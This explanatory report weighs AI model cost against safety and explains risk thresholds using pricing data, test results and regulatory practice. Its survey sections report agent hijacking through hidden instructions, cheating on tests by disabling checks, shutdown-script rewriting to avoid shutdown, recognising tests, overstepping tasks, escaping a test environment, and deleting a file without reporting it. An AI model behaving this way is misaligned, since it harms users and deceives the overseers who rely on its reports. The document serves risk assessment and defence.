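# Setting acceptable risk thresholds when safer AI models cost more

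## The choice between a cheaper and a safer AI model

An organization that wants to use artificial intelligence rarely builds its own. It picks a model, a trained system such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and either pays for access or downloads a free one and runs it. Models differ in price and in how well they guard against misuse, attacks and their own mistakes. Sometimes the model with stronger safeguards costs more, and the organization has to decide how much extra risk a given saving is worth.

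Rising AI bills have made the choice between a cheaper and a safer model more pressing. Ruwitch (2026), in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, reported that some companies were cutting costs by switching to cheaper models. But safety and cost each have several components, and a model can do well on one component and badly on another.

### What "less safe" can mean

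Developers train most models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help writing malware, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A model with weaker refusals gives such help more readily, and the harm tends to fall on strangers rather than on the firm that bought the model. Refusals are least durable in an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that users can remove the safeguards after release and that the developer cannot recall the model.

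Agent hijacking is a different weakness, and its likely victim is the user. An AI agent is a model that can use tools to read mail, run code or edit files. It usually receives its developer's instructions and the data it is working on together, without a firm separation. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, a file or a web page, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its owner. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested such attacks in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It frequently got an agent to run a program from an untrusted address, send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a personalized phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet.

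Some models also cheat on tests, which Hamin and Edelman (CAISI, 2025) define as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it. They searched CAISI's records and found agents that looked up the answers online, crashed a server instead of exploiting the flaw they had been told to find, and disabled a program's checks so that it would pass. On one internal cybersecurity benchmark, at least 4.8% of the runs succeeded by cheating; on two public benchmarks the figure was well under 1%. This matters to a buyer because an agent that disables a failing check at work delivers broken software that looks finished, and also deceives its user if it reports the job as done. Cheating also inflates the test scores that the buyer may have used to choose the model.

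Thin testing and unknown origin are harder to place, because they concern what the buyer knows about a model more than how the model behaves. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, notes that the training data of open-weight models remain opaque, and that firms must take extra care over where they get a model because a download can carry malware. This does not by itself make such a model dangerous. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that failing to measure a system's risk does not show the risk to be either high or low. An untested model may be as safe as a tested one, but the buyer has less reason to think so.

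How much a model's flaws matter depends on the job. One software executive told Kulp that a model from a company under Chinese government restrictions could carry its maker's biases, but that political bias would hardly affect the technical work his firm had in mind, such as routing requests between programs. Weak resistance to hijacking would matter much more for that work.

### What "cheaper" can mean

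Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. They charge more for the text the model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, ran seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks and recorded the models' list prices on 6 October 2026. Prices per million tokens ranged from $0.06 to $10 for input and from $0.40 to $50 for output.

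A model's list price is a poor guide to what it costs to use. In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had half the token prices of the larger Claude Opus 5.5, but an average task cost $1.49 with Sonnet and $0.60 with Opus. Sonnet cost more because it processed far more text. On one benchmark it took in 436,000 tokens per task, compared with 68,000 for Opus, and it scored no better than Opus on any of the benchmarks. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that the model with the lower list price cost more to use in about one in three of 336 comparisons.

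Much of the gap comes from the long hidden reasoning that many recent models produce before they answer, which the seller bills for. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens across runs in which a model reasoned.

Even cost per task can be misleading, because a model costs less to run when it gives up early. GPT-5.4 averaged under ten cents a task in tests by Sourati and colleagues, but it answered about a quarter of the questions without opening the data, and its scores on the five benchmarks ranged from 4% to 37%. A buyer who has to redo the failed tasks would want to know the cost per correct answer.

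Staff time and delays can also offset the savings from a cheaper model. Kulp reports that open-weight models may be cheaper in the long run but can be expensive to set up, because somebody must choose a model, find a place to run it, test it, perhaps adapt it, and write the rules for its use. Many companies host and rent out open-weight models, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that their listed prices were similar while speed varied widely. Sourati and colleagues report an extreme case, in which their cheapest model, GLM-4.7-Flash, took almost two hours per task on one benchmark, while GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive, took 49 seconds. The researchers ran GLM on their own machines, so their hardware may explain part of the difference.

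### Who makes the choice

A developer decides whether to release a model and with which safeguards. A quick release with less testing and fewer protections is cheaper for the developer. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write that much of the large-scale risk could come from such "go/no-go" decisions. In their example, a company that deploys a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with its help. The people exposed to that risk have no say in the release, and the developer cannot reverse it if the model's weights are open.

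An organization that buys a model can change little about the model itself, but it controls how the model is used, including which tasks it gets, which files it can open, and whether it can send money or only draft a letter. NIST observes that developers often have no information about how customers will use a system, that customers may overlook risks specific to their own use, and that the developer may not disclose how it measured risk. A model that passed its developer's tests as a chatbot may behave quite differently when it has access to a payroll.

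Governments both buy AI models and regulate them. A ministry buying a model for its staff faces the same choice as any other buyer, though the records it holds may be more sensitive. As regulators, governments set limits on what others may sell or use. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is too much, since the harms fall on society at large. So far, much of that judgment has stayed with the organizations that sell or use the models. The NIST framework prescribes no level of tolerable risk. Under it, organizations should define a reasonable level where no established guideline exists. They should also stop development and deployment where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risk is present, until someone can manage the risk.

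### Risk, expected loss and residual risk

Risk here means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. NIST's glossary of computer-security terms lists more than twenty official definitions of risk, and one of them, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", covers unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones. For comparing two models, it is more useful to follow Koessler and colleagues, who count only harms as risk and consider benefits later, when they ask what level of risk is worth accepting.

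Likelihood and severity need to be considered together, as a test by CAISI shows. The testers tried to hijack an agent into five acts, including sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious script, and stealing a user's files for ransom. The attacks worked 57% of the time on average. That average is a poor measure of the danger because it gives the harmless email the same weight as the theft of files. The theft succeeded less often than most of the others but would do far more damage. The malicious script was both likely to work and serious. Likelihood also depends on how many tries an attacker gets. When the testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

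Expected loss boils the two down to one figure. Multiply the probability of each harm by its size, then add up the results:

Expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + …

Here p is the probability of a harm in a given year and L is what it would cost. For harms that recur, the expected number per year replaces p. Expected loss is a convenient figure, but it doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A sure loss of $10,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million have the same expected loss, but a small business could absorb the $10,000 loss and might not survive losing $1 million.

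Buyers should compare models by their residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. NIST's *residual risk* entry gives much the same definition. A model with impressive filters that attackers can easily bypass may leave its owner worse off than a plainer model with no access to anything valuable.

### Why every choice implies a threshold

Every AI model on offer carries some residual risk, so a buyer has to choose between larger and smaller risks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model. Success rates differed sharply between models, so the choice still matters.

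A good test result does not mean zero risk either. When CAISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model with one of the better records against hijacking, the strongest known attack worked 11% of the time. That rate was low partly because the attacks were old. When CAISI and colleagues from the UK institute wrote new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time.

Buying no model also carries risk, because the work goes to people or older software, and people also misdirect files and open phishing emails. For this reason, NIST asks for a human baseline when a system is meant to assist or replace human work, though it admits that one is difficult to construct. It also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the effort uses resources that could have gone to the worst dangers.

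Whichever model an organization picks, it accepts some chance of harm. A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. Even without a threshold, a firm that signs a contract for a model with a 1 in 500 yearly chance of disaster has treated that risk as tolerable, at least at that price and with those alternatives. The same firm might accept the risk to save a million dollars but refuse it to save a thousand. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a study for the US nuclear regulator, argues that questions of acceptable risk are always choices between options, so no single number can express what a society accepts in every case.

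Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and writing the limit down beforehand makes that harder. They concede that a fixed limit also gives a company more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to handle its customer correspondence and is choosing between two models. The firm is hypothetical, and the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Model G, the guarded model, costs $2.0 million a year to run, while model C, the cheaper one, costs $0.8 million.

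Both models cause ordinary incidents, such as sending a file to the wrong customer, and each incident costs the firm $100,000 to fix. G causes two a year and C causes eight. Either model could also cause a disaster that costs the firm $200 million, such as a hijacked agent giving a criminal the entire customer database. The yearly chance of such a disaster is 1 in 2,000 with G and 1 in 500 with C.

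| Yearly cost, $ million | Model G | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary incidents | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Disaster | 200 ÷ 2,000 = 0.1 | 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4 |
| Expected loss (incidents plus disaster) | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| **Total expected cost** | **2.3** | **2.0** |

C has four times the expected loss of G, but it still costs the firm $0.3 million a year less on average, because it saves $1.2 million in running costs and adds $0.9 million in expected harm. C's advantage is larger in a year without a disaster, which is nearly every year. With the usual number of incidents, C then costs $1.6 million and G costs $2.2 million.

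Other defensible rules reverse the result. If the firm had decided beforehand to accept no more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster, C would fail and G would pass, however much money C saved. A firm that could not survive a $200 million loss also has reason to give the disaster more weight than the $0.4 million it adds to C's total. The $200 million covers only the firm's own losses, so the table omits any harm to the customers whose records the criminal now holds.

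## How much less safe, and how much cheaper

The firm in the worked example knows how often each model will fail and what each failure will cost. A real buyer has to estimate those numbers from published safety tests and price lists, which often cover different models and go out of date within months.

### DeepSeek and its American rivals

In September 2025 CAISI, which is part of NIST, compared Chinese and American models on safety and price. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. These included public benchmarks and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

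Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to turn them against their users. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

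For a buyer, "94% against 8%" is more useful than "12 times more likely". The same ratio could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and an agent that obeys 5% of attackers may already be too risky to manage a mailbox.

One of the American models cost 35% less on average than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model, and performed similarly across the 13 performance benchmarks. If it resisted attacks about as well as the American models did on average, it was both safer and cheaper than V3.1.

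The price comparison had reversed by April 2026, when CAISI ran a newer open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cloud servers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* compares its cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that came close to it in both ability and price per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, so that giving up early on a task could not make either model look cheaper. However, V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models in ability.

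Which of the two models was cheaper depended on the job. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. But it charged less for output ($3.48 against $4.50) and for cached input, which is text the service has already processed and kept ($0.0145 against $0.075). If an agent reads 400,000 tokens and writes 10,000 with nothing cached, the job costs $0.73 on V4 Pro and $0.35 on GPT-5.4 mini. If 97% of the input is cached, as can happen when an agent rereads the same files at every step, the job costs about $0.06 on V4 Pro and $0.08 on GPT-5.4 mini.

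### Safety tests from 2026

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covered ability and cost. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November 2026, gave safety results for a later version. Concordia AI, which runs a risk-monitoring platform in China, tested the model with and without guardrails, meaning protections added around the model. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Two firms using "DeepSeek V4 Pro" may therefore be running quite different risks if one uses a guarded service and the other runs the downloaded model without guardrails.

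Concordia AI also ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's defenses. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain for biological risks.

V4 Pro 0813 was less capable of dangerous tasks than the best open-weight and proprietary models, but Concordia AI warns against being reassured by that. A model that cannot carry out a complete cyberattack on its own may still follow instructions in an email to send a customer's file to a stranger.

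Safeguards look weaker still on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, published the paper.

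Irregular, an AI security firm, separately reported on GLM-5.3. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model repeatedly ignored instructions in some tests. In others, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack simulations at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model.

That last figure measures ability, as do many results that governments publish. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, includes a benchmark of how well models turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Such scores matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to release a model, but are little help to a firm that wants to know whether its mail agent will follow a stranger's instructions.

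Leading proprietary models misbehave as well. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. In another AISI exercise, testers put seven models through 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. Agents clearly overstepped the task 19 times across ten of those runs, according to *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (Zhang, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these acts and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer noticed and rejected it.

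### One test for many models

Results from different testers are hard to compare because each uses its own tasks and definition of failure. The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which makes comparison easier by running many models on the same benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

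OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The four open-weight models in the comparison cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, less often than the proprietary Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9%.

Gray Swan also tests how well safeguards hold when someone seeks help with chemical or biological weapons. Three of the newest models compare as follows.

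| Model | Cheated on ordinary tasks | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Small differences in the cheating scores may be due to chance. The benchmark has only 25 scenarios, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. That interval is too wide to rank Opus 5.5 reliably against models with similar scores, but narrow enough to separate it clearly from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

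Each score also applies only to the version tested. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, yet OpenAI's newest models now have the lowest rates. A firm that approved a supplier on last year's results, or that never updates its model, may be relying on a score that doesn't apply to the model it uses.

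The models rank differently on different hazards. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to hijacking, while attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in hijacking Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. For a firm that wants an agent to read mail from strangers, resistance to hijacking matters more than the cheating score.

### Whether safer models cost more

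Some large price gaps run in the direction the worked example assumes. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It reports that Chinese models are up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on marketplaces such as OpenRouter. That is the top of the range, and CAISI found a much smaller gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini when it counted the cost of finished work. Still, the ratio in the worked example, where G costs two and a half times as much as C, is not extreme.

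Some models don't fit the pattern. GPT-6.2 Sol is the cheaper of the two models that OpenAI released in November 2026, but it did only slightly worse on safety than GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's tests. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are paid proprietary models, yet they cheated more often than any of the free downloadable models Gray Swan tested. Claude Opus 5.5, which has a low cheating rate, cost less per task than the smaller Sonnet 5.5 in tests by Sourati and colleagues.

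In the hijacking contest with 13 models, CAISI and its partners found that more capable models were not always better at resisting attack. Prices follow capability to some extent, so a buyer who chooses an expensive model for its safety may be paying for other abilities, such as skill at mathematics.

Only some pairs of models therefore involve a trade-off between safety and price. A buyer can start by ruling out every model that is both less safe and more expensive per finished task than another model that can do the job. If only one model remains, the buyer doesn't have to decide how much risk to accept to save money.

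Another common choice is between the same model with and without protection. The price difference is then the cost of the protection, which the buyer may be able to add later.

### What the safeguards themselves cost

People who work on AI safety call the extra cost of a safer system the safety tax, or alignment tax. It can include lost ability if training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it worse at ordinary work. Another part is the computing power for classifiers, which are models that many services use to screen both harmless and harmful messages for danger. The tax also includes legitimate requests that the system refuses, because somebody then has to do that work by hand.

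On ability tests, wrongful refusals are easy to mistake for lost ability, because a model that declines a chemistry question gets the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer. Concordia AI audited its logs for refusals on these tests for this reason. A buyer can tell the two apart by running a sample of its everyday work with the safeguards on and then off, and reading the failures.

The cost of wrongful refusals depends on how often they happen. Suppose the firm in the worked example handles 500,000 letters a year and pays an employee $20 to deal with each one the agent wrongly refuses. If the agent wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000, the firm pays $10,000 a year, a tenth of the cost of one ordinary incident. If it wrongly refuses 1 in 50, the firm pays $200,000, and the safeguard has to prevent two ordinary incidents a year to cover that.

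Some protections cost almost nothing. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant failure. A few added lines of text removed about three quarters of the cheating. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the added text increased cheating in four models. A buyer would need to test the instructions on its own model before relying on them.

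Truly expensive protections face a commercial problem: a developer that pays for them may lose customers to one that does not. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, an essay on an online forum, answers that the developer need not apply them to everything. Suppose that thorough protection makes an action 100 times as expensive, and that only 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous enough to need it. The average cost then rises from 1 to

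0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 1.10

or by about 10%. The extra money could pay for close monitoring while the agent works, or for a slower and more heavily vetted model. The essay compares this with the way companies handle bank accounts, where a few trusted employees have access and everyone else sends them a request.

The plan depends on knowing in advance which actions are dangerous. The essay concedes that the plan would fail if serious risk were spread across many kinds of task, but calls this unlikely. One reader objected that "top n% of tasks" could mean several things and that classifiers already screen every prompt. The reply was that these classifiers mainly block directly hazardous questions, whereas the proposal concerns high-stakes tasks, such as work on an important database.

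Hijacking complicates this plan because the hidden instructions can arrive in even the most routine email. A firm cannot tell beforehand which message will be dangerous, but it can limit what an agent can access when that message arrives.

In the worked example, suppose only a tenth of the letters require access to the full customer database. The firm gives those letters to the guarded model G, sends the rest to the cheaper model C, and cuts C off from the database. If running costs and ordinary incidents are proportional to the number of letters, G costs $0.2 million to run and C costs $0.72 million. G has 0.2 ordinary incidents and C has 7.2, which together cost $0.74 million. The disaster can now happen only through G, so it adds at most $0.1 million. The total is at most $1.76 million, compared with $2.0 million for C alone and $2.3 million for G alone, and the yearly chance of disaster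 is no higher than with G alone. The firm has to keep the two streams apart, because most of the benefit disappears if letters that need the database end up with C and someone restores its access to save time.

### From a test rate to a yearly loss

Safety tests report failures per attempt, while a budget needs losses per year. To get from one to the other, a firm can multiply four numbers:

Yearly loss = attempts × success rate × share not caught × loss per incident

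"Attempts" means the hijacking attempts that reach the agent in a year. The success rate is the share of them that the model obeys. The share not caught is the fraction of those successful attempts that get past other safeguards, such as a limit on where the agent can send files or an employee who approves each one. Testing the model measures only one of the four numbers, the success rate.

In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, participants succeeded in 0.3% of their attempts to break the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% of their attempts to break the least resistant. Suppose G and C lie between those two, at 1% and 4%. Suppose also that the agent faces 1,000 attempts a year and that other protections catch 80% of the successful ones.

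| Step | Model G | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that succeed (1% and 4%) | 10 | 40 |
| Successes not caught elsewhere (20%) | 2 | 8 |
| Yearly loss at $100,000 each | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |

These are the two and eight ordinary incidents in the worked example, on the assumption that hijacking causes all of them.

The other protections can matter as much as the choice of model. If they caught only 60% of successful attacks, G would have four incidents a year and C sixteen. G would then cost $2.5 million a year and C $2.8 million, including running costs and the disaster, so the safer model would also be cheaper. A firm can estimate its own catch rate by staging attacks on the whole system, with its permissions and employees in place.

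The calculation assumes that the firm's other checks catch the same share of successful attacks for both models, which may understate G's risk. An attack sophisticated enough to fool a well-defended model may also get past those checks. If the checks missed 40% of the attacks that succeed against G and 20% of those that succeed against C, G would have four incidents a year instead of two.

The number of attempts is harder to find, since a firm's logs include only the attempts that somebody noticed. It may also differ between the two models, because attackers who learn that a model is weak have a reason to try it more often. Contestants are skilled and compete for prizes, so both models should do better against crude mass mailings than their contest scores suggest. But a determined criminal who targets this particular firm may do as well as the contestants or better.

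For some harms a single success is enough, and then the expected number of incidents is the wrong figure to compare. If each attempt has a probability *q* of causing an uncaught incident, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one incident in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In the example, *q* is 0.2% for G and 0.8% for C. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one incident is about 86% with G and more than 99.9% with C. G still has a quarter as many incidents, but a firm that cannot tolerate even one such incident a year should use neither model in this way.

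Repeated tries are probably not independent. In CAISI's earlier hijacking tests, about a fifth of the attacks still failed after 25 tries each. If the tries had been independent, almost all of the attacks would have succeeded within those 25. The same attack evidently kept failing on some tasks, so the formula can overstate how much an attacker gains by repetition alone.

Loss per incident varies enormously, and an average hides that. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports by users whose AI agents misbehaved, often by doing more than the user had asked. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of the reports negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a misfiled note, so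 the true share of severe cases could well be lower. If 3.4% of the firm's incidents were severe, it would have a severe one about every four years with C, at eight incidents a year, and about every fifteen years with G.

The same multiplication can put a value on a safeguard. A filter that stops half of the attacks that now succeed against C would prevent four incidents a year and save $400,000. It is worth buying if it costs less than that, including the cost of the letters it wrongly blocks. The method is much less reliable for the firm's $200 million disaster, because no ordinary test has enough runs to measure a yearly chance of 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000.

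### How far the tests can be trusted

A published attack success rate reflects only the attacks the testers used, and real attackers will try others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well in CAISI's tests, but not against attacks written specifically for it, and V4 Pro's safety scores fell sharply once Concordia AI's attacks could adapt. A low rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore better treated as a minimum for the real-world rate than as a forecast of it.

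Attackers can also reuse their work. CAISI and its partners tried attacks from the contest on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against the more secure models were particularly likely to succeed against the less secure ones, but the reverse was not true. A criminal who spends months attacking a popular, well-defended model may therefore get attacks that work on cheaper models without extra work.

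Some models behave differently when they suspect a test. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Concordia AI often saw such recognition in its shutdown tests and advises caution with those results, so the fall from 40% to 12% with guardrails is less reliable than it looks. If only the American models recognized tests before 2026, and behaved better as a result, comparisons from that period overstated the safety gap between American and Chinese models.

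Another objection is that many tests examine a model without the protections it would have in use. AISI turned the cyber safeguards off for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and warns that the results do not reflect public deployment. In the exercise that Zhang reported, the testers had also turned off some of the developers' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the setup did not represent any model it had in use, and OpenAI said the conditions did not reflect typical use.

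How much this objection matters depends on how the buyer will run the model. Someone who pays for access through the developer's service keeps the developer's filters, so a test of the bare model will probably overstate the danger. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and adds nothing is using the bare model, so the test applies. Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it with Claude behind Anthropic's safeguards. That comparison is fair for a buyer who would use both as supplied, but not for one who would build filters around GLM-5.3. Concordia AI's results for V4 Pro show that guardrails can make a large difference.

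Almost every tester has some interest in the result. Anthropic sells models that compete with the one it criticized. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary presented the 2025 evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's assessment, though Concordia AI says they agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek had no say in the findings. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on new benchmarks.

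Results from interested parties can still be correct, and some of these run against the interest of whoever produced or paid for them. CAISI, which has a mandate to assess "adversary" AI, reported that a Chinese model had become cheaper than its closest American competitor. Concordia AI, commissioned by DeepSeek, reported that V4 Pro's weak protection against deliberate attacks could make it risky to deploy, especially without external guardrails. Gray Swan published a very poor hijacking score for a model made by its partner Nvidia. Findings like these deserve more weight than a company's favorable comparison of its own product with a competitor's.

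## What makes a level of risk acceptable

A buyer with perfect estimates of a model's risk still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and chemicals have worked on this question for decades, and AI developers now borrow some of their methods.

### Acceptable, tolerable and negligible

Safety regulators often distinguish tolerable risks from acceptable ones, although many people use the words interchangeably. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, drew this distinction in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and expect to reduce it further when they can. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. A negligible risk is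 too small to influence behavior, apart from simple precautions. HSE's example is the chance of being killed by lightning, about 1 in 10 million a year.

In the worked example, the cheaper model C causes eight ordinary incidents a year. A firm that only tolerates these incidents has to keep counting them and looking for ways to prevent them, while a firm that accepts them can stop looking.

Businesses also talk about risk appetite and risk tolerance. Appetite usually means how much risk an organization is willing to take to pursue its goals, and tolerance means the most it will accept in a particular area. A firm may have a large appetite for AI projects that could fail and waste money, but almost no tolerance for leaks of customer records. Usage varies, and Koessler and colleagues list both terms as other names for a risk threshold, so it helps to check whether a company policy that states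 a "low risk appetite" gives an actual limit.

### Choosing options or setting limits

Fischhoff and colleagues argue that acceptable risk is always a choice between options. On this view, someone who picks an option accepts its costs, benefits and risks together because it looks better than the alternatives, and may still dislike the risk. The safest option is therefore not always the best one, and the same risk can become unacceptable if a better option becomes available.

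If a new model matched G's safety record at C's price, the firm would no longer have any reason to accept C's 1 in 500 yearly chance of disaster, even though that chance had not changed. If instead G were no longer available and the only alternative was an old system that leaked more files than C, C might become the sensible choice.

A fixed limit doesn't account for what a model costs or how much more a safer one would cost. The limit of 1 in 1,000 a year in the worked example would allow G even if G cost $20 million. It also gives the firm no reason to pay an extra $10,000 for a model ten times safer than G, because G already passes.

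Regulators' limits depend heavily on the alternatives. HSE set 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that any large industrial plant should impose on a member of the public. For new nuclear power stations it chose a benchmark ten times stricter, partly because a new station could broadly achieve it. HSE also advises against most significant housing developments near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE's later guide to its decisions, explains that turning down new homes is relatively inexpensive, whereas making existing sites safer costs much more.

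Even bans can depend on whether alternatives are available. Glazes containing raw lead once poisoned many pottery workers in Britain. Manufacturers developed glazes that released much less lead. These became standard, and the law then required them. A ban on the old glazes was easier to justify once potters had an alternative, even though the glazes were no more dangerous than before.

All this supports Fischhoff and colleagues, but their argument works best when the person choosing the option also bears the risk. People who live beside a chemical plant did not choose it over the alternatives, and without an upper limit, a large enough profit could justify almost any danger to them. HSE holds that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits. A limit also protects against a biased list of options. A firm can make C look good by comparing it only with worse models, but C's risk will still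 exceed a limit of 1 in 1,000.

A firm can use a limit to rule out the worst options and then compare the rest on cost and benefit. HSE calls its own numbers guidelines to be used with common sense, and says they "rarely bite", partly because most British industries do much better.

### One death or many

Safety regulators often set separate limits for individual risk and societal risk. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies in a given year. Societal risk is the chance that a single event kills many people. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of being killed by it. The plant could have accidents that each kill one person, about once a century, or an explosion that kills all 1,000, about once in 100,000 years. The individual risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases, but a society may be much less willing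 to tolerate the explosion.

Regulators show societal risk on a frequency-number (F/N) diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. A plant's risks form a curve that falls to the right, because large accidents are rarer than small ones. The limit is a line on the same diagram, and the plant fails if its curve rises above that line at any point.

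HSE sets one point on such a line by specifying that an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site should not happen more than once in 5,000 years. The slope of the line determines the limit for larger accidents. If an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer, the limit for 1,000 deaths is once in 100,000 years, but if it has to be a hundred times rarer, the limit is once in 2 million years. The steeper line reflects a special aversion to large disasters, and measurement can't settle whether a society should have that aversion.

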